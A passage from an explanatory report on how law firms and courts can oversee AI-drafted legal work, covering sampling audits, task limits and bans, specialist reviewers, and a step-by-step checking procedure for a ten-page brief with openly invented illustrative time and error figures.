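Small samples can't establish that serious errors are rare. If 30 randomly chosen briefs contain none, up to about 10% of the firm's briefs could still have one. Sampling also takes a lot of time. Law students spent roughly 130 hours on the Los Angeles audit of default judgments, but it revealed major defects that the court's own review had missed.

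### Limiting or barring the tool

An office can also limit AI to work that people can review properly. For each task, it compares how long the output takes to check with how long the work takes to do by hand. A chronology with page references would be suitable, but a memo with the conclusion that no court has ever accepted an argument would not, because the lawyer would have to repeat the search to check it.

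The pattern of time savings in the Los Angeles trial gives some support to limiting the tool to easier tasks, but the researchers did not test such a policy. A firm that adopts one loses any help the tool could have given with harder tasks, and staff may disagree about which tasks count as easy.

A ban goes further by removing the need to catch a tool's errors, provided that people obey it. Williams found that New York's legal institutions have asked for lists of tasks on which lawyers should not use AI, but nobody has the evidence to write them. The state's court system has nevertheless ruled out general-purpose AI for legal research and writing by its own staff, while treating translation and transcription as less sensitive.

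People may break a ban, as the intern in *CorMedix* did, and then hide their use of AI. Chambers could block chatbots on their own computers, but not on an intern's phone, so they still have to check citations as if somebody had used a chatbot.

### Giving oversight to a trained specialist

The person who used the tool is often badly placed to check its output. She may be short of time, already attached to the answer and unfamiliar with the tool's weaknesses. A firm could have a law librarian or an experienced cite-checker do the checking instead, who would see errors in many lawyers' work and learn which kinds recur.

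Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight into layers. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another studies results over days or weeks and changes the tool or how people use it, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. In a law firm, these could be the second reader, the librarian and the lawyer responsible for professional conduct. The framework is conceptual, and Gaube and colleagues don't test whether the layers reduce errors.

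Specialists also need authority and motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. For example, a librarian may know that a citation is wrong but lack the power to stop a partner from filing it.

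People may lose motivation if their job is only to check AI output. Faas and colleagues held four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops didn't measure how many errors participants caught. A specialist who checks AI output in a law firm might stay more engaged if she also trained colleagues and chose the tools.

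A large firm can spread a specialist's salary over many cases, but a solo practitioner can't. Bar associations or court libraries could offer a shared service. The lawyer who signs the brief would still be responsible for it. A specialist who doesn't know the field may also miss an omission that the lawyer would have noticed.

### A procedure for a ten-page brief

Suppose an associate uses AI to draft a ten-page brief with 30 citations and 12 quotations. A second reader helps her check it, and a partner signs. In the table, "tested" means researchers measured the step or a close equivalent, though not necessarily with lawyers. "Reasoned" means the support comes from theory, related experiments or known failures.

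| Step | Who | What they do | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Associate | Writes half a page on the issues, expected answers and leading authorities before using the tool | Partly tested, on other tasks |
| 2 | Associate | Searches for controlling and opposing authority before reading the draft | Reasoned |
| 3 | Second reader | Looks up every citation and compares the name, court and year | Tested, with software |
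| 4 | Second reader | Searches each cited opinion for the exact words quoted | Partly tested, with software |
| 5 | Second reader | Reads the cited pages, notes what they say, then compares the notes with the brief | Reasoned |
| 6 | Second reader | Uses a citator to see whether later courts have rejected a case | Reasoned |
| 7 | Associate | Compares each statement of fact with the client's file | Reasoned |
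| 8 | Associate | Runs an automated checker and resolves its flags by reading the sources | Checker tested, but not with lawyers |
| 9 | Partner | Reads the brief alongside the results of steps 1 and 2, and orders any changes | Reasoned |
| 10 | Second reader | Repeats steps 3 to 6 for every passage that has changed | Reasoned |

The associate searches before she reads the draft so that the draft's choice of cases doesn't steer her. The second reader looks up the citations before reading any pages, because there is no point in studying an argument that rests on an invented case. If she can't find a decision in any database, the associate removes it. The automated checker comes late in the process so that a clean result doesn't make anyone read less carefully. The partner signs only after step 10, which guards against what happened in *Brooks*, where the lawyer filed Claude's corrections unread.

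The procedure would take about ten hours, including two for the search in step 2 and nearly three for reading the cited pages. These times are invented but plausible. If the firm used to spend 20 hours on such a brief and the AI-assisted draft takes two, the procedure reduces the time saved from 18 hours to eight. When the deadline is too close, the partner can shorten the argument to leave fewer citations to check. A solo practitioner would have to do every step herself, preferably leaving a day between drafting and checking.

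The following figures, again invented, show how the errors might be distributed. The catch rates for the first two kinds of error are close to GPT-5's in the benchmark, and the other two are guesses.

| Error | In the draft | Assumed catch rate | Filed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Misquotation | 2 | 95% | 0.1 |
| Misdescribed holding | 3 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Missing authority | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |

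On these assumptions, the firm files between one and two of the nine errors, and nearly all of them are misdescribed holdings or missing authorities. The second reader might accept a judge's passing remark as a holding because the wording in the opinion matches the brief. The associate might miss a controlling case because it describes the issue in terms she didn't search for. If the partner doesn't know the case either, the firm will probably learn of it from the opponent's reply.
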